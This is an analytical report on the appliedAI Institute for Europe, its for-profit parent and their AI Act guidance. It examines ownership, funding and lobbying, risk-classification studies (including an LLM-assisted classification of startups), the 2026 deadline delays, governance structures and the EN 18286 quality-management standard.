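# appliedAI Institute for Europe: guidance for companies on trustworthy AI and the EU AI Act

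## The Institute, its sister company and the rules they explain

The appliedAI Institute for Europe is a German nonprofit company that publishes free studies, courses and software about artificial intelligence. Its publications include guides to the AI Act, the European Union's law on AI, for organisations that have to comply with it. The Institute started in summer 2022, has offices in Munich and Heilbronn, and employed an average of 35 people in 2025. In *We are the appliedAI Institute*, it describes itself as a "competence partner" for trustworthy AI.

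The name appliedAI causes confusion because a for-profit company, appliedAI Initiative GmbH (the Initiative), also uses it and publishes on the same subjects. The Initiative, the older of the two, sells AI consulting and training to companies and public bodies. According to its website, Andreas Liebl founded appliedAI in 2017 as part of UnternehmerTUM, the startup centre linked to the Technical University of Munich, and in 2022 it became a joint venture with the Innovation Park Artificial Intelligence (IPAI) in Heilbronn.

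### Ownership and money

The Initiative is the Institute's parent, so "sister company" is a loose description. In *AI Act Kompakt* (2025), the July 2025 slides of an introductory course for the Munich chamber of commerce, the appliedAI Institute for Europe called itself a nonprofit subsidiary of the Initiative. That was still true in spring 2026. REVISA Andresen's audit of the Institute's accounts, *Bericht über die Prüfung des Jahresabschlusses zum 31. Dezember 2025*, lists the Initiative as the only shareholder, with the full share capital of €25,000. The firm's audit of the parent, *Bericht über die Prüfung des Jahresabschlusses und des Lageberichts*, confirms the 100% holding and shows that one UnternehmerTUM company and one IPAI company each own half of the Initiative.

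The two companies also share a managing director, Liebl, who has run the nonprofit Institute alone since Frauke Goll left its management on 1 April 2026. The Institute's managing directors may sign contracts with a third party whom they also represent, so Liebl can act for both sides of a deal between parent and subsidiary. German corporate groups often arrange things this way. Under one such deal, the Initiative supplies the Institute with personnel, finance, marketing, events and strategy services. The price for 2025 is unclear. REVISA Andresen put it at €279,000 including tax in the Institute's audit and at €433,000 before tax in the Initiative's. The Institute may have recorded part of the charge under another heading.

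In 2025 the Institute took in €5.5 million in donations and €1.1 million from funding programmes. The programme money, about a sixth of this income, came from the Bavarian digital ministry for a project that helps startups, mid-sized firms and public bodies comply with the AI Act. According to the July 2025 slides, the KI-Stiftung Heilbronn, a charitable foundation, provides 100% of the Institute's funding, but that figure does not hold for 2025 as a whole.

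The Institute's entry in the German parliament's public register of lobbyists, Lobbyregister's *appliedAI Institute for Europe gGmbH* (2026), lists the IPAI Foundation as the source of gifts worth about €6.6 million. That sum equals the donations and the Bavarian grant together, so the entry probably counts the grant twice and the foundation gave nearer €5.5 million. It is unclear whether the IPAI Foundation is the KI-Stiftung under a new name. The Institute's *Press- & Brand Hub* still lists the KI-Stiftung as a supporter, but the page may be out of date, since it also still lists Goll as co-head.

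### The documents and their reach

Six publications matter most for a company preparing for the AI Act, and they come from both bodies.

| Document | Date | Issued by | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* | 2023 | Initiative | Sorts AI systems in company use into the Act's risk classes |
| Risk classification database | Page last changed September 2024 | Institute | Collects examples of classified systems |
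| AI Act Compliance Journey | Page last changed August 2024 | Institute | Helps a company find its way through the Act |
| Practical AI Act | Website, undated | Institute | Links the technical requirements to engineering practice |
| White paper on AI governance | June 2025 | Initiative | Organises responsibility for AI inside a company |
| Startup study | 2026 | Institute | Looks at startups under the Act |

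The two dates from 2024 come from the appliedAI Institute for Europe's site index and record the last edit, so the material may be older. For the Practical AI Act, the Institute's *Legal notice* on the site identifies the publisher and disclaims liability for whether the contents are correct, complete or current. The course slides carry a similar warning that the Institute gives no legal advice.

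The appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Compass 2025* (2025), a strategy brochure, reports over 4,200 downloads of the Institute's knowledge resources and more than 2,300 participants in its online courses. These are decent numbers for a small nonprofit, but they do not measure compliance. The download figure covers all these resources, with no separate count for the AI Act guides. Someone who downloads a guide may never open it, or may read it and still classify a system wrongly.

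### Who gains from the guidance

The Initiative earns money when companies find the AI Act difficult. In the 2025 annual report, which REVISA Andresen reproduces with the audit, its management writes that the German market for AI consulting grew by about 19% that year, while consulting overall grew by 0.5%, and that the stepwise arrival of the AI Act was one of the causes. Management counts "Responsible AI" advice, from training to company-wide governance structures, among the Initiative's growth areas. The Initiative lost €2.9 million in 2025 on revenue of €10.1 million.

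The two bodies' work on the AI Act also overlaps. On a page offering companies help with compliance, appliedAI lists Till Klein among the experts who support its customers. Klein works for the Institute, where he led the July 2025 course as head of AI regulation. The page also promotes the 2023 risk study, so free guidance and paid services appear together.

By contrast, the nonprofit Institute does almost all of the two organisations' lobbying on the Act. For 2025 it declared between €100,001 and €110,000 in lobbying costs, one full-time post and six named people. The Initiative declared at most €10,000 and a twentieth of a post, and listed no specific legislation, according to Lobbyregister's *appliedAI Initiative GmbH* (2026). The Institute lists one law, the AI Act, and three submissions on it. Lobbyregister's *AI Act* (2026) lists these submissions and their recipients. The Institute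 sent two short papers to members of the Bundestag in March 2025. A 15-page paper followed on 3 July 2025 and also went to parliamentary groups, committees and four federal ministries, including those for digital affairs and the economy.

The appliedAI Institute for Europe publicly favours rules that are easier to comply with, although one might suspect a consultancy's subsidiary of lobbying for complicated ones. On its press page, it asks for a code of practice on general-purpose AI that is workable for startups, smaller firms and public institutions, and its Bavarian project aims to cut the cost and time of compliance. A milder and more plausible worry is that the Institute has little reason to tell readers they need no further help, because it helps to shape the law, teaches it and belongs to a company that sells advice on it. Its classifications are still worth considering, but this incentive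 is a reason to check them against the legal text.

### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, works like the EU's product safety laws. It applies directly in every member state and across all industries. It mostly regulates AI systems according to their purpose, whatever technology they use. General-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, are an exception and have their own rules.

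A company's duties depend first on its role. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for anything other than private purposes. One company can be both. In an example from the Institute's slides, a large technology company supplies a general-purpose model, an IT firm builds a credit-scoring system on top of it, and a bank uses that system to judge loan applicants. The IT firm is the system's provider and the bank is its deployer. The applicants have no duties, but the rules exist largely to protect them.

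The second factor is the risk class. The European Commission distinguishes four:

- Unacceptable risk. Article 5 prohibits nine practices, such as social scoring and emotion recognition at work or in schools.
- High risk. Article 6 covers AI in products that already fall under the safety laws in Annex I, such as lifts and toys, and AI for the sensitive uses in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and border control.
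- Transparency risk, which the Institute calls limited risk. Article 50 requires disclosure, for instance that a customer is talking to a chatbot or that a video is a deepfake.
- Minimal or no risk. This covers everything else, including spam filters and most AI systems now in use in the EU, and the Act adds no rules for it.

The classes can overlap. A chatbot that screens job applicants would be high-risk and would also have to identify itself as a machine.

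Providers of high-risk systems have most of the work, most of it under Articles 9 to 15. The IT firm with the credit-scoring system, for example, must run a risk management process over the system's whole life and bring the risks down to an acceptable level (Article 9). It must show that its training data suit the purpose and check them for bias (Article 10). Before the system goes on sale, the firm must write the technical documentation (Article 11) and build in automatic logs so that someone can later trace what the system did (Article 12). It must give the bank instructions that state the system's accuracy and limits (Article 13). It must also provide an interface through which the bank's staff can understand and overrule a score, designed to counter the habit of trusting whatever the machine suggests (Article 14). The system itself must be accurate, robust and secure against tampering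 (Article 15).

Article 17 requires the provider to keep a quality management system, which consists of written policies and procedures for areas such as design, testing, data and incident reporting, with named people responsible. Before the sale, the provider must also put the system through a conformity assessment, a check against these requirements that the provider does itself in some cases and an outside body does in others. The bank has fewer duties, mainly to oversee and monitor the system in use and to report serious incidents.

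These requirements are rather abstract. The Act calls for "appropriate" accuracy, for example, but gives no figure that a credit score would have to meet. Technical standards are supposed to provide this detail. The Commission asks the European standards organisations to write them, and when it accepts a standard, it publishes the reference in the EU's Official Journal. The text then counts as a harmonised standard in the full legal sense, and a provider that follows it gains a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities assume the system meets the requirements the standard covers unless they can prove otherwise. Following a standard is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't must show by its own means that its solution is good enough, which is usually more work and much less certain.

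### When the duties start

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties apply in stages. The first eight prohibitions took effect in February 2025 and the rules for general-purpose models in August 2025. High-risk duties were due on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and a year later for AI in Annex I products. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), dated 8 July 2026, then changed this timetable. It amends the AI Act together with the EU's aviation safety and machinery regulations. The law firm Cuatrecasas reported in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) that the regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. It entered into force three days later.

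The European Commission gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in Annex III, which are mostly stand-alone systems, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI embedded in regulated products. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide from a private information site, lists delays of 16 and 12 months, which match the new dates when counted from the old ones. The Commission says the delays are meant to ensure that companies have support, such as standards, before the duties apply.

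The delay does not cover the transparency obligations of Article 50, which have applied since 2 August 2026, as the law firm COBALT stresses. The amendment also added the ninth prohibition, effective from December 2026, on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. It extended some relief for small firms, including simpler technical documentation, to somewhat larger ones.

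The dates and the list of prohibitions in the Institute's older material need checking. The July 2025 course slides stated that the deadlines would not move, which was the Commission's position at the time, and listed eight prohibited practices. A year later, both the statement about deadlines and the list were out of date.

### From seven requirements to binding law

The word "trustworthy", which appears throughout the Institute's publications, has a specific history in EU policy. In April 2019 the High-Level Expert Group on AI, a panel of outside experts advising the Commission, published non-binding ethics guidelines with seven requirements for trustworthy AI. The AI Act later turned many of these requirements into law, though unevenly and mostly for high-risk systems.

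| Requirement of 2019 | Main articles of the AI Act | Binding or voluntary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human agency and oversight | 14 (design for oversight), 26 (oversight by deployers) | Binding for high-risk systems |
| Technical robustness and safety | 9, 15 | Binding for high-risk systems |
| Privacy and data governance | 10 | Data governance binding for high-risk systems; privacy mainly a matter for EU data protection law |
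| Transparency | 11, 12, 13, 50 | Binding for high-risk systems; Article 50 reaches others too |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | 10 (bias), 27 (fundamental rights assessment by some deployers), 95 | Bias checks binding for high-risk systems; diverse teams and stakeholder participation voluntary |
| Societal and environmental well-being | 95 | Almost wholly voluntary |
| Accountability | 17, 72 and 73 (monitoring and incident reports after sale) | Binding for high-risk systems |

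The Act gives environmental well-being the least legal force of the seven requirements. Article 95 only encourages voluntary codes of conduct, which may include commitments to energy-efficient design and training. The main binding duty is on providers of general-purpose models, who must document known or estimated energy consumption. A firm that builds a high-risk recruitment tool can comply fully without measuring the electricity it uses. For a minimal-risk system, all seven requirements remain voluntary under the Act, as they were in 2019, although other laws, especially data protection law, still apply.

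The appliedAI Institute for Europe gives a shorter list in the *Compass*, which says that trustworthy AI follows principles such as fairness, transparency, robustness, accountability and inclusivity. These five cover four of the seven requirements in the table, because fairness and inclusivity both belong to the fifth. Human oversight, privacy and data governance, and societal and environmental well-being are missing. The list is open, as "such as" shows, and the brochure covers sustainability and social benefit elsewhere, as one of the Institute's focus topics for 2025. The other two gaps matter more to a company, because human oversight and data governance are legal duties for high-risk systems under Articles 14 and 10. The Institute's course slides include both articles, but someone who used the five principles as a checklist would miss them.

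## Working out which risk class an AI system falls into

The provider of an AI system works out the risk class itself, and the authorities may check the result later. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) contain its first interpretation of the high-risk rules with worked examples. They appeared on 19 May 2026, almost two years after the Act entered into force. By then, the Institute and the Initiative had already done their own classification work without official examples.

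### The steps in order

A company first checks whether its software is an AI system, whether the Act applies to it and whether Article 5 prohibits it. The Act defines AI systems broadly, as machine-based systems that infer from their input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. It does not cover military systems or those used purely for research. The company then checks whether the system is high-risk, which is usually the hardest question. A system can be classed as high-risk in two ways.

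The first way an AI system can be high-risk is under product safety law. The system must be a safety component of a product covered by one of the laws in Annex I, or be such a product itself, and that law must also require an outside body to assess the product. A part counts as a safety component if its provider intends it to prevent or limit harm, or if its failure would endanger people or property. The European Commission gives the example of software that tunes combustion in a household gas appliance, which is a safety component if a fault could produce carbon monoxide, even though the software is only meant to save energy. Software that only plans heating times around a household's habits is not a safety component, because a fault would mean a cold room or a higher bill.

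Some product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it follows harmonised standards. In the Commission's view, this option does not change the risk class, so a system can be high-risk even if no outside assessor checks it.

The second route is the list of sensitive uses in Annex III. Whether a system is on the list depends on its intended purpose, which is the use the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documentation. A system stays on the list even if a human approves every decision. Excluding a sensitive use in the small print may not change the classification either. If a vendor promotes an assistant for every kind of office work and rules out recruitment only in its terms of service, the European Commission would probably still treat the assistant as high-risk.

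A system on the Annex III list can escape the high-risk class through Article 6(3), which the Commission calls the filter. It has to meet one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by the grade applied for.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished, for instance by flagging contradictions in it.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or deviations from them, and does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review. A tool that finds inconsistencies in a teacher's grading is an example.
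- It prepares for an assessment, for example by finding the relevant legal provisions for an official who decides on benefits.

The European Commission reads these conditions narrowly. A tool that scores or ranks people's files, or just labels documents as more or less useful, does more than a procedural task. The filter also doesn't apply to any system that profiles people, which means evaluating personal aspects such as their performance or reliability. One of the Commission's examples is a tool that compares hiring decisions with earlier ones. It would meet the third condition, but it stays high-risk because it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

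A provider that relies on the filter must write down its reasons before the system goes on sale and register the system in an EU database. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) warns that a company cannot do this retroactively. Authorities can fine a provider that misclassifies a system to avoid the high-risk rules.

The last step is to check whether the transparency obligations apply as well.

### What was unclear in 2023

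The Initiative tried out an early version of these steps in its March 2023 risk study, while the law was still under negotiation. Staff took 106 AI systems from a public library of examples, all for ordinary business functions such as purchasing or customer service. They asked whether each was an AI system, whether the law covered it, whether it was prohibited and whether it was high-risk. They rated 19 systems (18%) as high-risk and 44 (42%) as low-risk, and could not decide on 42 (40%). The remaining one was possibly prohibited. The high-risk share could therefore have been anything from 18% to 58%. It also varied a lot by function. Nine of the ten human resources systems were high-risk, while 13 of the 14 in marketing and sales were low-risk.

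The unclear cases are the most useful part of the study today because the Initiative traced them to specific gaps in the draft law. Three years later, the Commission answered many of the questions raised by these gaps.

| Question in the 2023 study | Commission's draft answer in 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Does an EU or a national definition decide what counts as critical infrastructure? | An EU directive supplies the definition, and the rule covers only operators that a member state has identified as critical |
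| Does a company that looks for money laundering act on behalf of the police? | No, if it does so to meet its own legal obligation |
| Where does a recommendation end and task allocation begin? | Tips to couriers about busy areas are not task allocation if couriers can ignore them without any consequence |
| Which legal definition of "safety component" applies? | Only the AI Act's own |
| Does a backup system mean that a part is no longer a safety component? | For critical infrastructure, the provider should take the backup into account, but there is no firm rule |

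The Initiative expected companies to choose the high-risk class when in doubt. It also reported that its talks with EU institutions suggested most unclear cases could end up in the lower-risk class. On the points in the table, the draft is mostly consistent with the institutions' view.

A software vendor may not know whether its customer is on a member state's list of critical operators, because the customer does not have to tell the vendor. The European Commission says the vendor can choose to meet the high-risk requirements anyway, or the customer can demand this in the contract. That works legally, but some vendors will pay for compliance they did not need.

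### The database of 641 systems

The appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risk Classification Database* (2024) contains the Initiative's 106 systems and another 535 that the Institute added in September 2024. Researchers at the University of Kaiserslautern had classified those 535 before April 2023. Hauer, Krafft, Sesing-Wagenpfeil and Zweig describe that work in *Quantitative study about the estimated impact of the AI Act* (2023). Their examples are all German and come from a national AI platform's online map of AI projects.

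Across the whole database, almost 30% of systems are high-risk and about 10% are unclear. Without the Initiative's batch, the figures for the Kaiserslautern batch are roughly 30% high-risk and only 4% unclear. The Initiative's team could not classify 40% of its systems, although both teams were applying drafts of the same law. The teams looked at different examples, and the Kaiserslautern batch probably includes many medical devices, which are easier to classify. But the gap is so wide that the share of unclear cases may reflect how much doubt each team tolerated as much as how vague the law was.

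The Institute acknowledges the database's limits. The classifications predate the final law, so they do not apply the Article 6(3) filter, and some references are out of date (Annex II is now Annex I, and Article 52 is now Article 50). Many descriptions were too short to classify the systems with confidence. The Institute also used GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model, to sort the Kaiserslautern systems by business function, which probably explains why the database lists language training for sailors under customer service.

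The Institute says in its slides that the database leaves out AI for specific industries such as medicine. This is doubtful, because in the same slides it points out the high number of medical devices in the database.

The Institute recommends that companies look up similar systems and check whether the reasoning behind those systems' risk classes applies to their own. This is sensible, but the database gives reasons only for the Initiative's batch, and there only for high-risk and unclear cases. For the other 535 systems, it gives only a label under a superseded draft of the Act. The database is useful for finding comparable systems, but a company still has to go through the classification steps itself.

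### The study of 628 startups

The largest of the three efforts is the appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, published in 2026 as part of its Bavarian project. It covers 628 German AI startups and 2,451 use cases, and software did most of the sorting:

1. An OpenAI model with web search collected the use cases from the startups' public material, with details such as purpose, users and type of data.
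2. Five language models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google and Mistral, each assigned a risk class to every use case. They followed a prompt in which the Institute's lawyers and AI experts had turned the Act into instructions.
3. The program took the most common answer. In a tie it chose the lower class.
4. Two reviewers checked the result independently, discussed any doubts and could overrule the models.

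Each startup then received the class of its riskiest use case. The reviewers could not classify 69 startups, usually because the public description lacked a decisive detail. Of the other 559, none had a prohibited system, 142 (25.4%) were high-risk, 147 (26.3%) had transparency obligations and 270 (48.3%) were low-risk.

The Institute reports removing 69 startups from an initial list of 687, which leaves 618, not 628. Since 69 is also the number of unclassified startups, someone may have copied the wrong figure. It is also unclear how much the reviewers checked. The Institute writes in one place that they went through every classification, and in another that they checked "600-plus use cases", which would be about one per startup.

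The study's classifications of borderline cases have held up well. The Institute argued that software that plans shifts from predicted customer numbers might be low-risk, but could easily become high-risk if it uses employees' characteristics. The European Commission later made nearly the same distinction. Its example of a high-risk system is a retailer's scheduling system that ranks workers by punctuality, missed shifts and customer ratings, and gives the best shifts to the highest-ranked. The filter cannot exempt that system. A system that assigns work by stated availability, or by who holds a forklift permit, is not high-risk.

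Predictive maintenance, where software estimates when a part will need repair, is harder to classify. The Institute thought it might be low-risk for factory machines but high-risk for wind turbines, as part of critical infrastructure. The Commission's draft lists the detection of worn parts as a safety function where a missed repair could directly lead to physical harm. But it places a maintenance tool for gas pipelines outside the high-risk class, because the existing safety systems keep working without it. For a wind farm, the classification would depend on whether the operator is listed as critical and whether something else would stop the turbine if the software missed a fault. The turbine's maker would also have to check the product route.

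The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority. According to *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026* (2026), by the compliance software vendor Secure Privacy, the consultation on the draft ran until 23 July 2026 and the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. The draft predates the final text of the 2026 amendment, which also changed the EU's machinery regulation, so companies, especially machine builders, should check the draft's examples against the amended law.

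### Is a quarter more than the Commission expected?

The Institute's main finding is that the share of high-risk systems is far higher than the Commission originally assumed. In its 2021 impact assessment, the Commission estimated that 5% to 15% of all AI applications would be high-risk. The Institute concludes that this estimate does not apply to German AI startups and asks the EU to revisit it.

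The Commission counted applications, while the Institute counted companies by their riskiest application, so this comparison does not work. The startups have about four use cases each, so the two measures can differ a lot. If each of the 142 high-risk startups had exactly one high-risk use case, those would be about 6% of the 2,451 use cases, near the bottom of the Commission's range. The real share is probably higher, since a firm that sells one recruitment tool may well sell two, but the published results by startup cannot show whether it is above 15%.

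Two other choices affect the figure. Because official guidance was lacking, the appliedAI Institute for Europe did not apply the Article 6(3) filter, and this can only raise the high-risk share. It also excluded the 69 startups whose risk class was unclear. Including them puts the share between 22.6%, if none of them is high-risk, and 33.6%, if all are.

The study does give a decent rough estimate of how many German AI startups may have to deal with the high-risk rules for at least one product. About a quarter is plausible, perhaps somewhat less once the filter applies. This estimate is useful for planning support and supervision, but it is not evidence that the Commission underestimated the reach of its own law.

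### How accurate is the tool?

The Institute reports an accuracy of 89.6% for its classification tool, whose code is public. The figure comes from comparing the models' majority answer with the reviewers' final decision.

| Reviewers' decision | Models: high-risk | Models: transparency | Models: low-risk | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High-risk | 142 | 0 | 0 | 142 |
| Transparency | 6 | 140 | 1 | 147 |
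| Low-risk | 49 | 2 | 219 | 270 |
| Total | 197 | 142 | 220 | 559 |

The models and the reviewers agreed on 501 of 559 startups (142 + 140 + 219), or 89.6%. Nearly all the disagreements were about startups the models had rated high-risk. The models gave 197 startups that rating, and the reviewers kept it for only 142 of them, or 72%. Without the reviewers, the study would have reported a high-risk share of 35%. The reviewers accepted all but one of the 220 low-risk labels and did not raise any startup to high-risk.

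The models may have been so cautious that they missed nothing, but the reviewers saw the models' labels before deciding, and people tend to accept a plausible answer they are shown, especially one that gives them no reason to worry. The 89.6% therefore measures how often two people agreed with a suggestion. To measure accuracy, the Institute would have needed reviewers to classify at least a sample without seeing the labels. It writes that it decided against stronger methods because the study was exploratory. That is reasonable for a survey of the market, but it makes "accuracy" the wrong word for the result.

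A startup that runs the tool on its own product should look more closely at a high-risk label, since the reviewers overturned more than a quarter of those labels. It should be even more careful with a low-risk label, because a wrong one could leave the company without documentation it legally needs, and the study was least able to detect this kind of error.

The models also had only marketing texts and other public descriptions to work with, but people who know their own systems can have trouble classifying them too. Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025), in *Self-Service or Not?*, studied 78 employees of a company with over 100,000 staff who classified AI systems with a step-by-step web tool. They watched 11 employees at work and let the other 67 use the tool alone. Of the ten observed users who answered a follow-up survey, only half felt confident classifying a system this way. Of the 67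 who worked alone, 21 had difficulties with particular questions, and nine of these named the question of whether an Annex I law covers their product and requires an outside assessment. The observed users also struggled with the term "safety component".

The Initiative found some of these same obstacles in 2023, as did the Institute in 2026, so better product descriptions alone will not remove them. Schnitzer and colleagues recorded behaviour and confidence but did not check whether the answers were right, so their study cannot show whether people were more accurate than the models. Definitions and examples were the most popular kinds of help, while only 9% of people clicked through to an expert's contact details. The tool also included the Article 6(3) filter, so it was possible to apply the filter despite the lack of official guidance.

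### Should the obligations wait?

Based on its results, the appliedAI Institute for Europe recommended that the EU delay both the high-risk rules and the transparency obligations. It also recommended that authorities give credit for good-faith efforts and use fines only as a last resort.

The best argument for delay is that the technical standards were not ready. The European standards bodies missed their April 2025 deadline and a second one that August, according to Tristan Marcelin's *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service. Without a delay, companies would have had to comply in August 2026 with little idea of how to do it well. Another argument is the cost. The Institute cites a 2021 estimate that a firm with 50 employees would spend €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year to bring one high-risk product into compliance. The median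 startup in the study had raised between €1.4 million and €2.4 million, depending on its risk class, so compliance could take 9% to 22% of all the money it had raised.

However, a delay harms the people the rules protect. Someone whom biased software rejects for a job in early 2027 will not have the Act's high-risk safeguards. Lewis Silkin gives the example of a sandwich shop chain that faces unannounced hygiene inspections, while the software that screens its job applicants has no equivalent regime. Systems already on the market when the rules start are also largely exempt until their design changes significantly. If that cut-off moves along with the deadline, more systems will be exempt, some of them for years. A delay does not make compliance cheaper either. The Institute advises startups to classify their systems early because late redesigns are expensive, and a distant deadline makes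 that advice easier to ignore.

On balance, delaying the high-risk rules was reasonable, mainly because the technical standards were missing. The claim that a quarter of startups are high-risk adds little to the case, since a fair deadline depends on how hard the rules are to follow, not on how many firms must follow them. The case for delaying the transparency rules was weaker, because a company does not need a technical standard to tell customers that they are talking to a chatbot. Marking AI-generated content so that others can recognise it is harder, and 59% of the 111 generative AI startups in the study had transparency obligations of some kind. The EU made roughly this distinction when it postponed only the high-risk rules, though it gave certain providers of content generators already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking rule.

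## Dividing responsibilities and setting up quality management

A company that provides a high-risk system has to turn the Act's requirements into tasks for specific people. This requires both interpreting the Act and judging data pipelines, and lawyers and engineers can usually do only one of the two. *AI Act Governance*, a June 2025 white paper from the appliedAI Initiative, addresses this problem. Its centrepiece is the AI Act Governance Pyramid, which divides the work into three layers.

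The pyramid came out of two working groups that the Initiative ran in 2024 with more than 15 corporate partners. One group, for governance and compliance staff, interpreted the high-risk requirements, matched them to existing international standards and listed the documents a company should be able to produce. The other, for engineers, translated the same requirements into practices for MLOps, the tools and routines for building, releasing and monitoring machine-learning models. The groups worked in parallel so that the Initiative could see where cooperation between compliance staff and engineers breaks down.

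### The three layers

| Layer | Who acts | What comes in | What goes out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Orchestration | Management, AI governance and data governance | The law, a list of the company's AI systems, reports from the other layers | Risk classes and roles, a list of gaps, policies, assigned responsibilities |
| Integration | Data and machine-learning architects, data and AI stewards, risk managers | The policies | Shared tools with built-in checks, document templates, dashboards |
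| Execution | Product owners, data scientists, engineers | The tools and templates, a planned AI system | A tested system, with logs and documents as evidence |

The orchestration layer starts with an inventory of all AI systems and determines each system's risk class and the company's role. It then compares existing policies with the resulting obligations and fills the gaps. The Initiative advises companies to decide "strategically" which risk classes to implement, but this choice covers only which products to build. A company that sells a high-risk product must meet all the obligations that come with it.

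appliedAI illustrates the integration layer with a short example: a data validation step fails when the data miss a quality threshold, and this blocks deployment. At the IT firm that builds a credit-scoring system, it might work as follows. Governance staff read Article 10 on training data and decide that at most 2% of the records for a high-risk system may lack an income figure. (The Act sets no such limit.) Architects program this check into the data platform that all the firm's projects share. When the credit-scoring team prepares a new version, the check finds that 5% of the records have no income, and the release stops. A data engineer traces the problem to one supplier of records, the team replaces them, and the second check succeeds. The platform stores both results with the version of the data.

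These results then go into the technical documentation, which the firm needs for the conformity assessment, and onto a dashboard for the governance staff. If one project fails the check, it probably has a data problem, but if most projects fail, the 2% limit may be unrealistic, and the governance staff can change it for all projects at once.

The method's automatic checks only catch problems that someone thought to measure, so a dataset can pass a check for missing incomes and still contain hardly any applicants over 60. The Initiative also doesn't say, in its description of the pyramid, who may override a blocked release. A company should decide this in advance so that it doesn't have to do so while a customer is waiting.

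### The cycle and the quality gates

The Initiative describes the traffic between the layers as six steps:

1. The orchestration layer identifies the obligations and the gaps.
2. The integration layer builds the new rules into tools and processes.
3. Staff evaluate these controls and report possible improvements.
4. Project teams apply the controls to their AI systems.
5. The teams collect logs and documents at each stage of development.
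6. They test the system and prove that it conforms before release.

The third step seems to come too early, because staff can't evaluate controls properly before any project has used them. The list makes more sense as two loops, where the first three steps develop the rules and the last three apply them. The results of the second loop are then used in the next evaluation.

The second loop includes quality gates, points where a project waits until the required information is complete. appliedAI calls for one at every stage of development but describes only the first and the last in any detail. At the planning gate, the team documents the system's purpose, risk class and obligations. It also decides whether to build or buy, now that it can estimate the cost of compliance. At the final gate, the team must show that the system meets all the legal requirements. A cautious company can have the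 other two layers or an outside auditor recheck this evidence.

### Who does what

To staff the layers, the Initiative revised its 2024 list of skill profiles for machine learning. Each profile is a set of tasks, and one person may have several profiles. The list now has 13, three of them new. The new profiles cover setting the rules (AI governance), checking that projects follow them (AI stewardship), and looking for possible harm throughout a system's life (risk management).

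The older profiles gained new tasks. Data engineers now look for bias and reduce it, data stewards audit the data, and product owners track every obligation of their project. Machine-learning engineers perhaps gained the most, since they now design the logging and human oversight, monitor the system after release and report incidents.

The last of these tasks is assigned to the wrong role. An engineer who released a faulty model would have to report the fault, possibly against the wishes of the project's own manager. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), suggests that a quality manager handle incident reports and a member of the quality assurance team handle monitoring. The engineer will often notice a fault first, but someone outside the project should decide whether to report it.

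### Certifying a company and regulating a product

The white paper's most important distinction is between existing management standards, which start from the organisation, and the AI Act, which starts from the product. The best-known of these standards for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. A company certified under it has shown that it manages AI in an orderly way, with a policy, clear responsibilities and regular reviews. But certification is little evidence that a particular credit-scoring system meets the Act. An authority investigating that system will want its test results, data records and instructions.

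In webinar slides from July 2026, the British standards body BSI (2026) compares the Act's quality management requirements with ISO/IEC 42001 and with ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management. BSI finds that neither standard covers a strategy for complying with the Act, the reporting of serious incidents, or communication with authorities. ISO/IEC 42001 does include controls for data management, but a company can choose which controls to apply. BSI has some interest in pointing out these gaps because it publishes the newer standard that fills them. But Smith reports in the newsletter article *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that the EU's AI Office had already indicated in May 2024 that ISO/IEC 42001 did not fully match the final Act.

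The Act also regulates the organisation behind the product, through the quality management system (QMS) that Article 17 requires, so the distinction is less absolute than the Initiative's wording suggests. A company can run one QMS for all its products as long as it keeps evidence for each.

### What Article 17 requires

Article 17 lists 13 elements that the QMS must cover. The first is a strategy for compliance, including the conformity assessment and the handling of later changes to the system. The provider also needs procedures for design, development and testing, a list of the technical standards it applies, and rules for managing data. It must cover risk management, monitoring after the sale and incident reporting as well. The remaining elements are communication with authorities and customers, record-keeping, resources (including secure supplies) and a framework that makes managers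 and staff accountable for all of this.

Some providers can build on processes they already have. If another EU law already requires a provider to have a QMS, as for medical devices, the provider may add the AI elements to that system. Financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance meet most of the requirements of Article 17 by following those rules. A bank that developed its own credit-scoring system would still have to add risk management, monitoring after the system goes into use, and incident reporting.

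In the white paper, Araceli Alcala, a regulatory affairs manager at the medical technology company Carl Zeiss Meditec, similarly recommends that a company first record what it already has, then compare this with the Act and "just implement the missing pieces". This is good advice for a maker of medical devices, whose QMS already deals with product safety and regulators. A software startup may have to build nearly the whole system. A company with only an ISO 9001 or ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is somewhere in between, and BSI's three gaps are a good place for it to start.

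### EN 18286, the new standard

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have since written a standard, EN 18286, specifically for Article 17. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), dated 30 July, describes it as the first published standard in support of the AI Act. It applies to providers of AI systems in any sector.

EN 18286 has also been cited in the Official Journal, which is required for the presumption of conformity. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) lists the legal act as Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 and the standard's application date as 14 October 2026. The Commission announced the citation on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). Material from the summer can be misleading on this point. BSI's press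 release of 23 July, *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026), credited the standard with a presumption of conformity almost three months too early.

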